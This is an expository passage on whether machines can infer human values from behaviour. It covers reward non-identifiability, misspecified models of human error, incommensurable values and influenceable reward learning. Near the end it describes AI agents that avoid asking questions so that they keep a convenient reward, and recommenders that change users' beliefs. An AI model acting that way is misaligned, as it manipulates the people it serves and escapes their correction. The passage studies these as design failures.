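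## The view that the tools work only if the model of human behaviour is right

The second camp accepts the mathematics of the assistance game but denies that more data must lead to the truth when nobody has checked $\pi_H$, the machine's model of how a person acts given what she wants. Several accounts of a person may fit her behaviour equally well, and then no amount of data can distinguish them (a failure of identifiability). It may also be that every account the machine considers is false, in which case more data can still make it confident in one of them.

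### One behaviour, many explanations

Suppose the novelist has chosen blunt replies over gentle ones 73% of the time, and the machine is programmed to model her as picking each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the option's reward and $\beta$ is how reliably she picks what is better for her. At least three explanations fit her choices.

| $\beta$ | Reward of blunt minus reward of gentle | Meaning | Predicted share of blunt |
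|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | She mildly prefers blunt replies and chooses fairly reliably | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | She prefers them more strongly and chooses less reliably | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | She prefers gentle replies and tends to pick what she likes less | 73% |

If $R$ is the reward function in the first row, the rows are the pairs $(2, R)$, $(1, 2R)$ and $(-1, -2R)$. The formula depends only on the product of each pair, which is $2R$ in every row. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities of her choices under each. Here that ratio is always 1, so even after a million choices the odds still equal the prior odds.

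Confusing the first two rows does no harm if the machine only has to rank replies, but it matters when the machine weighs her preference against something else, such as the nuisance of a question. Confusing the first and third is worse, because a helpful machine that accepts the third will send gentle replies to someone who wants blunt ones. If the machine instead assigns some probability to each of these two rows and maximises expected reward, it sends blunt replies only if its prior for the third row is below one third.

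Nobody takes the third row seriously for a novelist choosing between replies, and engineers normally exclude it by requiring $\beta$ to be positive. That requirement is the engineers' own assumption about people, and the machine couldn't have learned it from her choices.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem in general form. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*. The planner takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all her good sense and biases. A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ are *compatible* with her policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

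They then suppose that the machine already knows the person's whole policy. Even so, every reward function is compatible with that policy under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and output what she does. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever the machine does, it cannot rule out a reward function on which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Watching a person in enough different environments resolves some older ambiguities about rewards, but it does not necessarily resolve this one.

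### Whether simplicity can choose

Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that this habit, known as Occam's razor, isn't enough for a machine to infer people's values from their behaviour. They measure a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps.

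1. Any compatible pair yields her behaviour, since one only has to feed the reward function to the planner. So the shortest program for her behaviour is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.
2. Given her behaviour, a few more lines of code are enough to build an absurd pair. One is the planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero for everything. Another is a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else. A third flips both signs in the second pair.
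3. The absurd pairs are therefore almost as simple as any compatible pair can be.
4. Flipping both signs in the *sensible* pair, the one that people would recognise as her real wants and her real weaknesses, also leaves her behaviour unchanged and adds almost no length.

Under the first absurd pair, the novelist wants nothing. Under the second, she wants to do exactly what she does and has never made a mistake. Under the third, everything she does is a mistake. The proofs hold for programming languages in which the steps above are short. Someone could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair is the single character 0, but the program would then be short only because of the choice of language.

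Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. They cite an experiment on *anchoring*, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to include the size of that effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change her mind when someone words the question differently. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that the sensible pair contains a great deal of information that isn't in the behaviour.

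Critics reply that the same argument would rule out simplicity as a guide in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one can build absurd pairs there too, such as an empty initial state plus a law that lists everything that ever happens. In the human case, the sensible pair may also be very complex without being more complex than its rivals. Human behaviour is complicated, and perhaps the shortest program that generates it works by planning for a reward. The absurd pairs would then have to contain that program and would be slightly longer.

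Even a slight difference in length can matter a lot, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability. If flipping both signs takes ten bits, the flipped pair starts out about 1,000 times less probable than the original. This makes the fourth step much weaker, although the ten-bit figure depends on whether the language makes maximising or minimising the shorter instruction. The argument also relies on the guess that the shortest program for a human being contains a planner and a reward at all.

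The comparison with physics is weaker on another point. A physicist loses little by using the wrong theory if its rival predicts the same result for every possible experiment. But *Preferences as an instinctive stance* argues that we attribute preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them, rather than to predict them better. Two accounts of the novelist can predict exactly the same behaviour and still imply opposite ways of helping her.

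Asking her has the same problem, because her answer is one more action. A planner that makes her pick the reply she likes less would also make her say that she likes it. To learn from the answer, the machine has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she likes.

Mindermann and Armstrong propose building in *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation alone cannot supply. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive is a very small one. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and often agree, so people must already share some such assumptions. They hope that a few of these would be enough for data to determine the rest.

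### What each kind of data can pin down

Suppose an engineer gives the machine a correct model of behaviour, with $\beta$ known and positive. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what would remain uncertain after infinitely many observations in one environment.

| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
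| The actions of someone who always acts optimally | Any change of rewards that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The actions of someone who chooses noisily, by the rule above | Shaping, and the division of reward among an action's possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length | Only rewards for impossible events |
| Error-free comparisons between the same stretches | At least the scale of the rewards, and sometimes more |

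*Shaping* means adding a bonus whenever the person enters a situation and taking it back, adjusted for discounting, when she leaves. The bonuses cancel along any path, so they don't change her choices, and an observer can't tell whether they are there. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same limit for data on noisy behaviour.

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. How often someone picks the reply she likes less shows how strongly she prefers the other one, whereas error-free choices show only which reply she prefers. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise. A machine can therefore use people's mistakes to infer the strength of their preferences only if it has the right model of how people make mistakes.

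Not knowing how reward is divided among outcomes causes trouble when circumstances change. Suppose the novelist keeps sending stories to a magazine that accepts half of them, and the machine works out that sending one is worth 1 to her. An acceptance might be worth 3 and a rejection −1, or she might just like sending stories off, so that both outcomes are worth 1. Her behaviour fits both accounts. Now a new editor accepts only one story in ten, and the machine has to decide whether to submit the next one for her. On the first account, submitting is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, and on the second it is still worth 1.

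*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this is typical. For the standard models of behaviour, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine uses the reward function in the environment where it was learned, but the function may not work in a new one. Data from several environments help. If the machine had also watched her deal with a magazine that rejects nearly everything, it could have told the two accounts apart.

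Behaviour alone doesn't determine every reward, so economists assume the values of some of them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this by counting. With ten situations and four actions in each, there are 40 rewards to find, but behaviour supplies only three independent probabilities per situation, or 30 numbers. If the economist fixes the reward of one action in every situation, for instance by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero, 30 unknowns remain and the data determine them all. If the assumed zeros are wrong, the other rewards will be wrong too, even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly.

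### A posterior with no true hypothesis

In all these cases, the true reward function is at least among the candidates. When it isn't, the machine may not stay uncertain. Suppose the novelist picks the blunt reply 70% of the time, and the machine has only two hypotheses, on which she picks it 90% or 40% of the time. Both are false. Each blunt choice adds $\ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81$ to the log odds in favour of the first, and each gentle choice subtracts $\ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79$. The average change per choice is

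$$0.7 \times 0.81 - 0.3 \times 1.79 \approx 0.03.$$

After 200 choices, the expected log odds in favour of a false hypothesis are about 6, or odds of about 400 to 1. A machine this confident gains little by asking questions. Even a perfectly reliable answer about tea or coffee would improve on acting at once by only about 0.0025, far less than the 0.1 the household robot loses by interrupting.

Individual results also vary widely around the average, since the log odds after 200 choices have a standard deviation of about 17. If the novelist picks blunt 140 times, the odds are 400 to 1 for the first hypothesis, but if she picks it 133 times, they are nearly 200,000 to 1 for the second. Roughly a third of runs of 200 choices favour the second. Over thousands of choices, the luck averages out and the posterior settles on the first.

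The posterior favours the hypothesis that is least wrong by a particular measure, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a true probability $p$ and a hypothesised probability $q$, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This gives 0.154 for the first hypothesis and 0.184 for the second, which differ by the 0.03 above. Confident errors increase the divergence sharply. If the first hypothesis had predicted 97% blunt choices instead of 90%, its divergence would have been 0.462, and the posterior would have settled on the second. The machine would then have become nearly certain that she prefers gentle replies, even though she picks blunt ones 70% of the time.

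Real models of people are richer than this, but they can fail in the same way. In an essay on such failures, Steinhardt and Evans simulate a woman, Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. She cares about finishing it, but puts the work off until the last day. One model assumes that she acts optimally apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of delay, it assigns a very high probability to the paper not being worth the effort to her, because an optimal agent who cared would have started on the first day. A second model allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to give immediate costs extra weight, so that tomorrow always looks like a better day to start. This model never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

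On the ninth day Alice writes the paper, and the first model's estimate of how much she cares returns almost to its starting point, because her behaviour over the whole week now counts as noise. A machine using this model to manage her calendar might have cancelled the paper on day six.

### Why better prediction is not enough

Testing a model's predictions may not reveal that it is wrong about what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which she enjoys boredom predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time, and a model that has her goal right but gets small details wrong may do worse. The difference shows only when a short cut appears. She takes it, but the first model predicts that she will carry on with the task.

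An obvious objection is that someone working towards a goal behaves differently in many small ways from someone who likes being bored, so a model that gets her motives right should eventually predict her behaviour best. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not certain, because in language modelling, systems that ignored grammatical structure predicted the next word better than systems built around it.

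Their example of Bob is harder to resolve by testing predictions. Bob smokes, and would continue even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in any imaginable situation. Most people would still hesitate to say that an assistant serves Bob's values by offering him cigarettes.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolated the difficulty in what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*, which removes all the practical obstacles. A machine is given unlimited computing power and a table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what that human wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

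Christiano argues that more accurate prediction isn't enough, because a perfect model of an expert only lets a machine copy the expert, mistakes included. To do better than the expert, the machine needs a model of error that specifies which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought. In narrow tasks such as driving, people are close enough to rational for a simple error model to work, but he doubts that one would work for designing a city or running a company.

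### Better models of error

The most direct reply is to improve the model. Researchers have developed inverse reinforcement learning methods for people who discount hyperbolically and for people who dislike risk. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person as someone who thinks a little, acts, and then thinks again. The system can infer a goal from a failed attempt, because a person with limited foresight may try sensibly and still fail. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces the single number $\beta$ with a separate one for each feature of the task, since someone demonstrating the task to a robot may attend to some features and neglect others. It also uses different numbers for the person's first demonstrations and for those she gives after the robot asks about something specific.

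These improvements help. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 experiment by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong behaviour models can produce large errors in the inferred reward and that these errors shrink as the models improve. No model of a person will be entirely right, though, so it matters which modelling errors a machine can tolerate.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an exact answer for the noisy-choice rule. If the real person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best one, the machine learns a reward function with the right best policy, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. If the only error is a wrong positive value of $\beta$, the learned reward function also ranks all policies correctly. This helps supporters of the hidden-quantity view, who have mostly relied on this rule. The guarantee doesn't cover Alice, because on most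 days her most likely action was the wrong one.

The standard models tolerate no error about how heavily a person discounts the future or how her actions affect the world. Suppose she discounts rewards by a factor of 0.95 per day and is indifferent between a reward of 21 now and 100 in thirty days. A machine that assumes a factor of 0.99 will conclude that the later reward is worth about 29 to her instead of 100. Skalse and Abate prove that even mild errors of this kind can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function.

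If the machine instead tries to learn people's biases from data, by learning planner and reward together from behaviour, the problem of the absurd pairs returns. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the two in separate steps in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, found significant practical difficulties. Separating the steps is easiest when the machine can study people on tasks where it already knows the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a game in which the server gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing. If the reward is known and there are some restrictions on what the player might believe, the machine can infer her beliefs, rather than her reward, from her behaviour.

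### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

A more modest aim is for the machine to detect when its model has failed. It can do this by comparing each hypothesis with the data, but not by using posterior odds, which only compare the hypotheses with one another. If the novelist picked blunt replies 90% of the time, 200 choices would contain about 180 of them, with a standard deviation of about 4. At 40%, they would contain about 80, with a standard deviation of about 7. The observed 140 is more than eight standard deviations from either figure, so a simple check rejects both hypotheses, even though the posterior odds favour one of them by 400 to 1.

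Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a check of this sort into a robot arm. The robot estimates $\beta$ along with the reward parameter $\theta$, keeping a joint posterior over both. If some $\theta$ explains what the person does, the posterior favours that $\theta$ and a high $\beta$. If none does, she looks random on every hypothesis and the posterior moves to low values of $\beta$. (Since doubling $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ changes no prediction, the researchers fix the length of $\theta$, so that $\beta$ has a definite meaning.)

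Their robot moved cups from a shelf to a table, and its model included three things a person might care about: efficient movement, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. From a simulated perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot inferred the right $\theta$ and the highest available $\beta$. From a real person's less tidy demonstration, it inferred the right $\theta$ and a lower $\beta$. The researchers then simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which the model didn't include. The posterior spread almost evenly over all values of $\theta$, at the lowest values of $\beta$. A robot with this posterior can stop and ask, or disregard the demonstration and carry on as before.

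Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain an unfamiliar want fairly well with its existing hypotheses and attribute the rest to slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as the robot's list of possible wants grows. Alice's case shows another limit. The model that misread her also treated the amount of noise as unknown, but it attributed her behaviour to noise only on the ninth day. Until then, it had a neat but false explanation in which she was behaving sensibly.

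Detection also has a limit in principle. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action some chance can be explained as noisy pursuit of some reward. A machine with a flexible enough reward function can therefore fit Alice perfectly and pass the check, even though the reward it has learned may not be hers. Detection works best for models too simple to explain everything, but today's reward models are large neural networks. Training several of them doesn't help if they all share the same assumption about how people choose.

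### Sensors and independent labels

Perception has both faults. If a shadow makes the pedestrian detector fire in five successive frames and the software treats the frames as independent, each firing multiplies the odds by 18. A one-in-ten chance then becomes odds of about 210,000 to 1 in favour of a pedestrian who isn't there. As in the novelist's case, a wrong model of the evidence produces great confidence in a false answer.

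A sensor's reports can also fit two opposite models of the sensor. Suppose a household robot's camera reports that the cup is in the left cupboard. The camera may be right 90% of the time, in which case the cup is probably on the left, or wrong 90% of the time, in which case it is probably on the right. If the two cupboards are equally likely beforehand and the robot never opens one, no number of reports will show which model is correct. But if it opens the left cupboard and finds the cup there, the odds shift towards the reliable camera by a factor of 9, and three such successes shift them by a factor of 729. Opening the cupboard shows where the cup is without relying on any theory of how the camera works.

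Independent labels solve both problems for a sensor. Engineers can use them to choose between hypotheses that no amount of unlabelled data could separate, and to find confident answers that are wrong, even if every hypothesis they started with about the sensor was false. For example, an engineer who sees the car brake for shadows can drop the assumption that frames are independent.

For wants, the nearest equivalent is a task whose goal the experimenter sets, like the house plans that Laidlaw and colleagues gave their Minecraft players. Such tasks can test a model of how people pursue goals, and would reveal the error in a model that assumes people always act against their goals. Applying the result elsewhere requires assuming that people pursue their own goals the way they pursue assigned ones. Someone who builds efficiently from a blueprint in an experiment may still put off writing her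 novel for years.

Another candidate is the choice a person makes after careful thought. Steinhardt and Evans mention the idea that decisions tend to match people's true values better when they take more time, consult experts or try the options first. A machine could use these considered choices to check how it interprets hasty ones, and in Bob's case that might be enough to show he would rather not smoke. But treating a considered choice as the correct answer is a normative assumption, and considered choices are still behaviour.

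Engineers also make assumptions like this when they test a detector in dry weather and then use it in the rain. If they are wrong, they can find out when the car reaches the shape the detector was trying to identify. But a machine that has the novelist's preferences backwards can still predict her choices perfectly, so checking its predictions may not reveal the error.

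## The view that some questions about values have no settled answer to find

The first two camps disagree about how well a machine can learn the novelist's reward function, but both assume that she has one. The third camp doubts that she always does. If she has no preference between two options, a machine can't discover one from her choices, and it is mistaken if it grows more certain of one as it watches her. The camp's arguments concern people torn between values, groups whose values conflict, and people whose wants change because of the machine that is learning them. These arguments support different conclusions, and the Bayesian has good replies to some of them.

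### Neither better nor equally good

Suppose the novelist has to choose between keeping her teaching job and taking a year off to write. She has thought about both and judges neither to be better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other. Her school now offers her another £200 a year. The job is clearly better than it was, but she still doesn't think it better than the year of writing. So the original two options can't have been equally good.

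This is the *small-improvement argument*. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated the pattern as the mark of incommensurability. Ruth Chang, who has written on the subject since the 1990s, thinks that such options can still be compared. A great composer is plainly a better artist than a hopeless sculptor, so the two are comparable. If the sculptor improves a little at a time until he is great as well, it is hard to believe that any one small improvement made comparison impossible. The composer and the great sculptor must therefore also be comparable, even though neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang says that they are *on a par*.

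An obvious reply is that one option is better and the novelist just doesn't know which. Suppose her estimate of the difference between them, in money, is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of £10,000. A £200 rise moves the chance that the job is better from 50% to 50.8%, so she still can't say which is better. Ignorance explains her hesitation as well as incommensurability does, and for careers it may be the right explanation, since nobody knows how a year of writing will turn out. It is less convincing for tastes, where it is hard to say what the person is ignorant of. In Chang's example, someone has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, finds neither better, and wouldn't put a slightly more fragrant coffee ahead of the tea either.

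In a 1997 paper, John Broome suggested that the comparison is vague. Suppose the teacher's salary rises one pound at a time, so that the year of writing is better at the lowest salary and the job is better at the highest. If the options in between are incommensurable in Raz's sense, there is an exact pound at which the claim that writing is better changes from true to false. Broome found it more plausible that "better", like "bald", has no exact cutoff. He also defended the principle that if it is false that the job is better but not false that writing is better, then writing is better. If this principle holds and "better" is vague, there is no salary at which it is false that either option is better. Other philosophers reject the principle.

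*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) brought Chang's classification of these positions into AI safety. For an engineer, the important division is between ignorance and the other two positions, vagueness and incommensurability. If the novelist doesn't know which option is better, a probability is the right way to represent her situation. If the comparison is vague, a common treatment counts one option as better only when it is better on every acceptable way of making "better" precise. This gives a set of rankings without probabilities, which is also the natural way to represent incommensurability.

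### A probability over weights and a set of weights

Suppose a person cares about security and creative work. Option X scores 10 on security and 0 on creative work, while option Y scores 0 on security and 10 on creative work. If security has weight $w$ and creative work has weight $1-w$, X is worth $10w$ and Y is worth $10(1-w)$. Suppose also that every value of $w$ from 0.3 to 0.7 is acceptable.

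| Option | Scores | Value at $w=0.3$ | Value at $w=0.5$ | Value at $w=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (10, 0) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Y | (0, 10) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Improved X | (11, 0) | 3.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

A machine that uses the set counts one option as better only if it is better at every acceptable weight, so it counts neither X nor Y as better. The improved X is better than X at every acceptable weight, but it is still worse than Y at a weight of 0.3, so neither the improved X nor Y counts as better. X's security score could be anything from about 4.3 to 23.3 without changing this result.

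A machine that spreads a uniform probability over the same weights instead ranks the improved X first. The average weight is 0.5, so X and Y tie at 5, and the improved X scores 5.5. An improvement of 0.001 would also have put it first. This machine will also look for more information. If it knew the exact weight, it could pick the better option each time and expect 6 instead of 5, so it should give up as much as 1 to learn the weight. If no exact weight exists, it gives up value to look for something that isn't there, and it will treat whatever the novelist replies as evidence.

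In *Hard Choices* (1986), the philosopher Isaac Levi built a theory of choice on sets of this kind. On his theory, an option is admissible if it is best under at least one weighting the person hasn't ruled out. X and Y are both admissible, but a compromise scoring (4, 4) isn't, because it is worth 4 at every weight and the better of X and Y is always worth at least 5. Comparing options in pairs would not have excluded the compromise, since neither X nor Y beats it at every weight. If several options remain, the person may use secondary values to choose among them. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, note that Levi allowed that someone might lack a single weighting either because she has had no time to work one out or because there is none. They add that some ethical theories forbid using a single weighting. Kantians, for example, hold that putting a price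 on a person violates her dignity.

Sets have a practical weakness. A machine that holds the improved X may swap it for Y, since Y isn't worse, and then swap Y for the original X, since that isn't worse than Y. Both swaps are permissible, but together they lose the machine a point of security and gain it nothing. A designer can prevent this by forbidding the machine to accept anything worse than what it has already given up, but then how the machine treats X and Y depends on what it used to hold.

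A set also doesn't determine what the machine should do. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) points out that the machine must still settle on one option when it acts, whether by a hidden weighting, by an arbitrary tie-break or by asking a human every time. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, and Spizzirri infers from this that for such values "there is no right weighting to know". On this view assistance games have a basic flaw, because they can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has but not about whether she has one.

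This criticism is correct about the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it. If a robot gave a 20% chance to the novelist having no reward function, it would have no number to use for that 20% when averaging over reward functions. The claim about weightings is less secure. It depends on Berlin's pluralism, which is influential but which many philosophers dispute, and the small-improvement argument supports the claim only to the extent that the argument withstands the replies about ignorance and vagueness.

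### Forced choices that look like noise

If some people do lack a single weighting, the usual data don't show it, because labellers normally have to pick one of two answers. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model these forced choices by supposing that a person torn between two values settles on some weight whenever she has to choose, and that this weight varies randomly around a typical one.

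If the novelist's weights average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks X and Y equally often over repeated choices. She picks the improved X over Y about 59% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a difference in reward of 0.38. A machine that assumes a single reward function would therefore model her as someone with a mild preference who makes mistakes, although she has made none.

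Benavoli and colleagues also derived the pattern of this apparent noise. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the differences between the options on her two values, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of her weight, the noise has a standard deviation of

$$\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|.$$

If one option is a point better on both values, the noise is zero and she always picks it. If each option is better on a different value, the noise is large. The data may therefore help distinguish someone who wavers only when her values conflict from someone who is careless in every choice, but a model with one fixed noise level can't represent that difference.

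They propose letting people answer that neither option is better. They prove that forced choices can remove a machine's incentive to defer to a rational person and that allowing this answer restores the incentive. The answer is ambiguous, though, because a labeller may choose it when she is torn, when she is tired, or when she thinks the options are about equally good. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, observed that systems which accept such answers usually treat them as uninformative or as near ties, and so fail to recognise when people are torn.

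Being torn may also end in a way that has no parallel in perception. Chang holds that when a person's reasons are on a par, she can commit to one option and so create a new reason for it. If the novelist commits to writing, she will probably choose writing consistently from then on. A machine that has watched her will infer that she preferred writing all along. It will predict her next choice correctly but misinterpret her earlier ones.

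In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) extend Chang's idea from one person to everyone with a stake in an AI system. They separate *normative uncertainty*, which a machine can reduce by learning more about its environment, from *normative indeterminacy*, where the people concerned have no agreed standard for the machine to learn. Under indeterminacy, they argue, developers should set up ways for those people to deliberate and object. They define dissent as feedback that falls outside the range of earlier inputs and challenges the grounds for consensus. Such feedback can, in their view, be the best sign that the system's objective needs changing, though a statistician might discard it as an outlier.

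### Rankings that no population can satisfy

Lack of agreement doesn't prove that there is nothing to agree on, but Eckersley offers a more formal reason for doubt. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved that certain plausible principles for ranking possible populations can't all be true. (Eckersley sets aside the best-known impossibility theorem, Kenneth Arrow's on voting, because some of its assumptions may not apply to AI systems.) One of Arrhenius's theorems starts from the principle that some population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living. Combined with three more principles, this produces a circular ranking.

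1. Make everyone in P slightly happier and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't make things worse, because the original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living.
2. Now level everyone's welfare to slightly above the newcomers'. If there were enough newcomers, this equal population is at least as good as the unequal one.
3. Make everybody in the equal population slightly happier. This is an improvement.

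The resulting population is better than P, but its members still have lives barely worth living, so P should be at least as good. No complete ranking can satisfy all four principles.

Learning the ranking from people doesn't avoid the problem. A reward model's scores form a complete ranking, so they must violate at least one of the principles, however many comparisons its developers collect. Eckersley adds that the conflict will also appear in the choices of the human supervisors, who share the intuitions behind the principles.

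Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain. One way is to leave some comparisons open. At least two links in the circle must be open, because if only one were, the others would settle it. For example, if steps 1 to 3 all hold, the final population is better than P, so nobody can consistently treat that comparison as undecided. The other way is to spread probability over complete rankings. Every such ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1, and at least one principle must have at least a 25% chance of being violated.

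This argument supports the third camp less than it may seem to. An engineer whose four sensors contradict one another concludes that at least one is faulty, not that the object has no position. Someone who believes in moral facts can likewise conclude that at least one of the four principles is false, and some philosophers do reject the one about excellent lives. But nobody knows of a way to check a moral principle as an engineer can check a sensor against the object. Eckersley declines to pick a principle to give up, because uncertainty is high and there is no political consensus, which is a reason for caution whether or not a right answer exists. One of Eckersley's two proposals even uses probabilities, as a Bayesian would. The theorem does establish that a machine with no uncertainty about such rankings must be overriding an intuition that many people hold strongly.

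### Wants that change while the machine learns them

A person's values may also depend on what the machine does. The discussion so far has treated them as fixed, whether or not they form a ranking. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, observes that learning values differs from learning facts because the machine already has values while it learns, and these can affect what it tries to find out.

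In Armstrong's example, taken from a comedy sketch, a machine is split evenly between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which value is right. If it judges its later actions by its present mixed values, a cake counts 0.5 and three deaths count 1.5. Asking is equally likely to lead to the cake or the deaths, for an average of 1. Not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the machine doesn't ask. This is a design error. A machine that judged each later action by the values it would then hold would expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 from asking, so it would ask.

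A subtler error remains. Suppose the machine has worked out that the answer will be "cake" but its design changes its values only when it hears the answer. Asking is then worth 1, and staying ignorant is still worth 1.5. No Bayesian could behave like this about a matter of fact, because someone who knows what the evidence will be has already updated on it. Armstrong therefore requires that no action should change the expected probability that a given utility function is the correct one:

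$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(u \text{ is correct}) \mid a\bigr] = P(u \text{ is correct}) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Armstrong calls this *conservation of expected ethics* and adds that it must also hold conditional on every fact. Otherwise a machine that expects to hear "whichever is harder is right" would still avoid asking. Bayes' rule guarantees the condition for ordinary facts, but designers have to build it in for values, because the machine may be able to affect what people will tell it.

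Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, identified when learning a value amounts to learning a fact. In one example, a child is deciding between banking and medicine and will adopt whichever career the first parent she asks recommends. Banking is easier, so success in it brings a reward of 10, compared with 1 for success in medicine.

If her parents are certain to agree, their answer is already a fact, and she can learn it by asking either parent. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she chooses her values by choosing whom to ask. She will ask her mother even if doing so carries a penalty of 1, since that leaves her with 10 − 1 = 9 rather than 1, although the penalty makes things worse by the standards of either career.

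In a case between these two, each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, so the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent she asks. This meets Armstrong's simple condition and looks like ordinary learning, but it differs when her parents would disagree. If her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", no fact about her right career exists before she asks. Either parent's answer always makes the career they name correct, so a prior fact would have to make both banking and medicine correct, and only one can be. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if a background fact of this kind settles every answer, and they show that a learning process works like Bayesian updating only if it is uninfluenceable.

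They also trained simulated agents on a version of the example. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to pursue the banker's money without asking either of them. As long as it didn't ask, its reward stayed an even mixture of the two careers, and it scored 4.9 by that measure but −0.1 by the doctor's standard.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined the same difficulty using a model in which, unlike in the assistance game, the machine can change what a person wants. Suppose a recommender system can show a user conspiracy videos that would turn him into a believer. By his present values, the system should never show them, even if he became a believer, but by the values he would then have, it should always show them. No policy is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such a situation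 *normatively ambiguous*.

In this case, the machine may have no uncertainty about what the user wants now, what he would want after each video, or how likely each change is, and better sensors or more data wouldn't settle which of these wants should count. A designer could include the user's changing wants in the state of the world, as the assistance game does with fixed wants, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle the question either.

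Scoring each moment by the user's wants at that moment rewards the machine for converting him. The first video is worth −100 by his original values and each later one is worth 100 by his new values, so the total is positive by the third video. Scoring everything by his initial wants protects him if he starts out sceptical, but it traps him in his beliefs if he starts out as a believer. It can also make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine serving his initial wants would push him into poetry and keep him there.

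Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each one either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious. The most cautious rule lets the machine act only in ways that every version of the person would like at least as much as inaction, which in the conspiracy example means doing nothing. They also found that the influence could look welcome in a different story with exactly the same mathematics, such as one in which the machine is a teacher or a therapist, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone whose judgement should count.

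This is the third camp's hardest argument to answer by appealing to ignorance, because it applies even to a machine that knows everything about what a person wants. It doesn't require incommensurable values either, since each version of the person may have a complete ranking. The gap arises only where a machine can affect what people want and different versions of a person would disagree about what is best.

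Perception has only a weak equivalent of this. A car that sounds its horn may make a pedestrian jump back, which changes the position it is measuring. But there is still a fact about where she is now, and the horn doesn't change whether hitting her would be bad.
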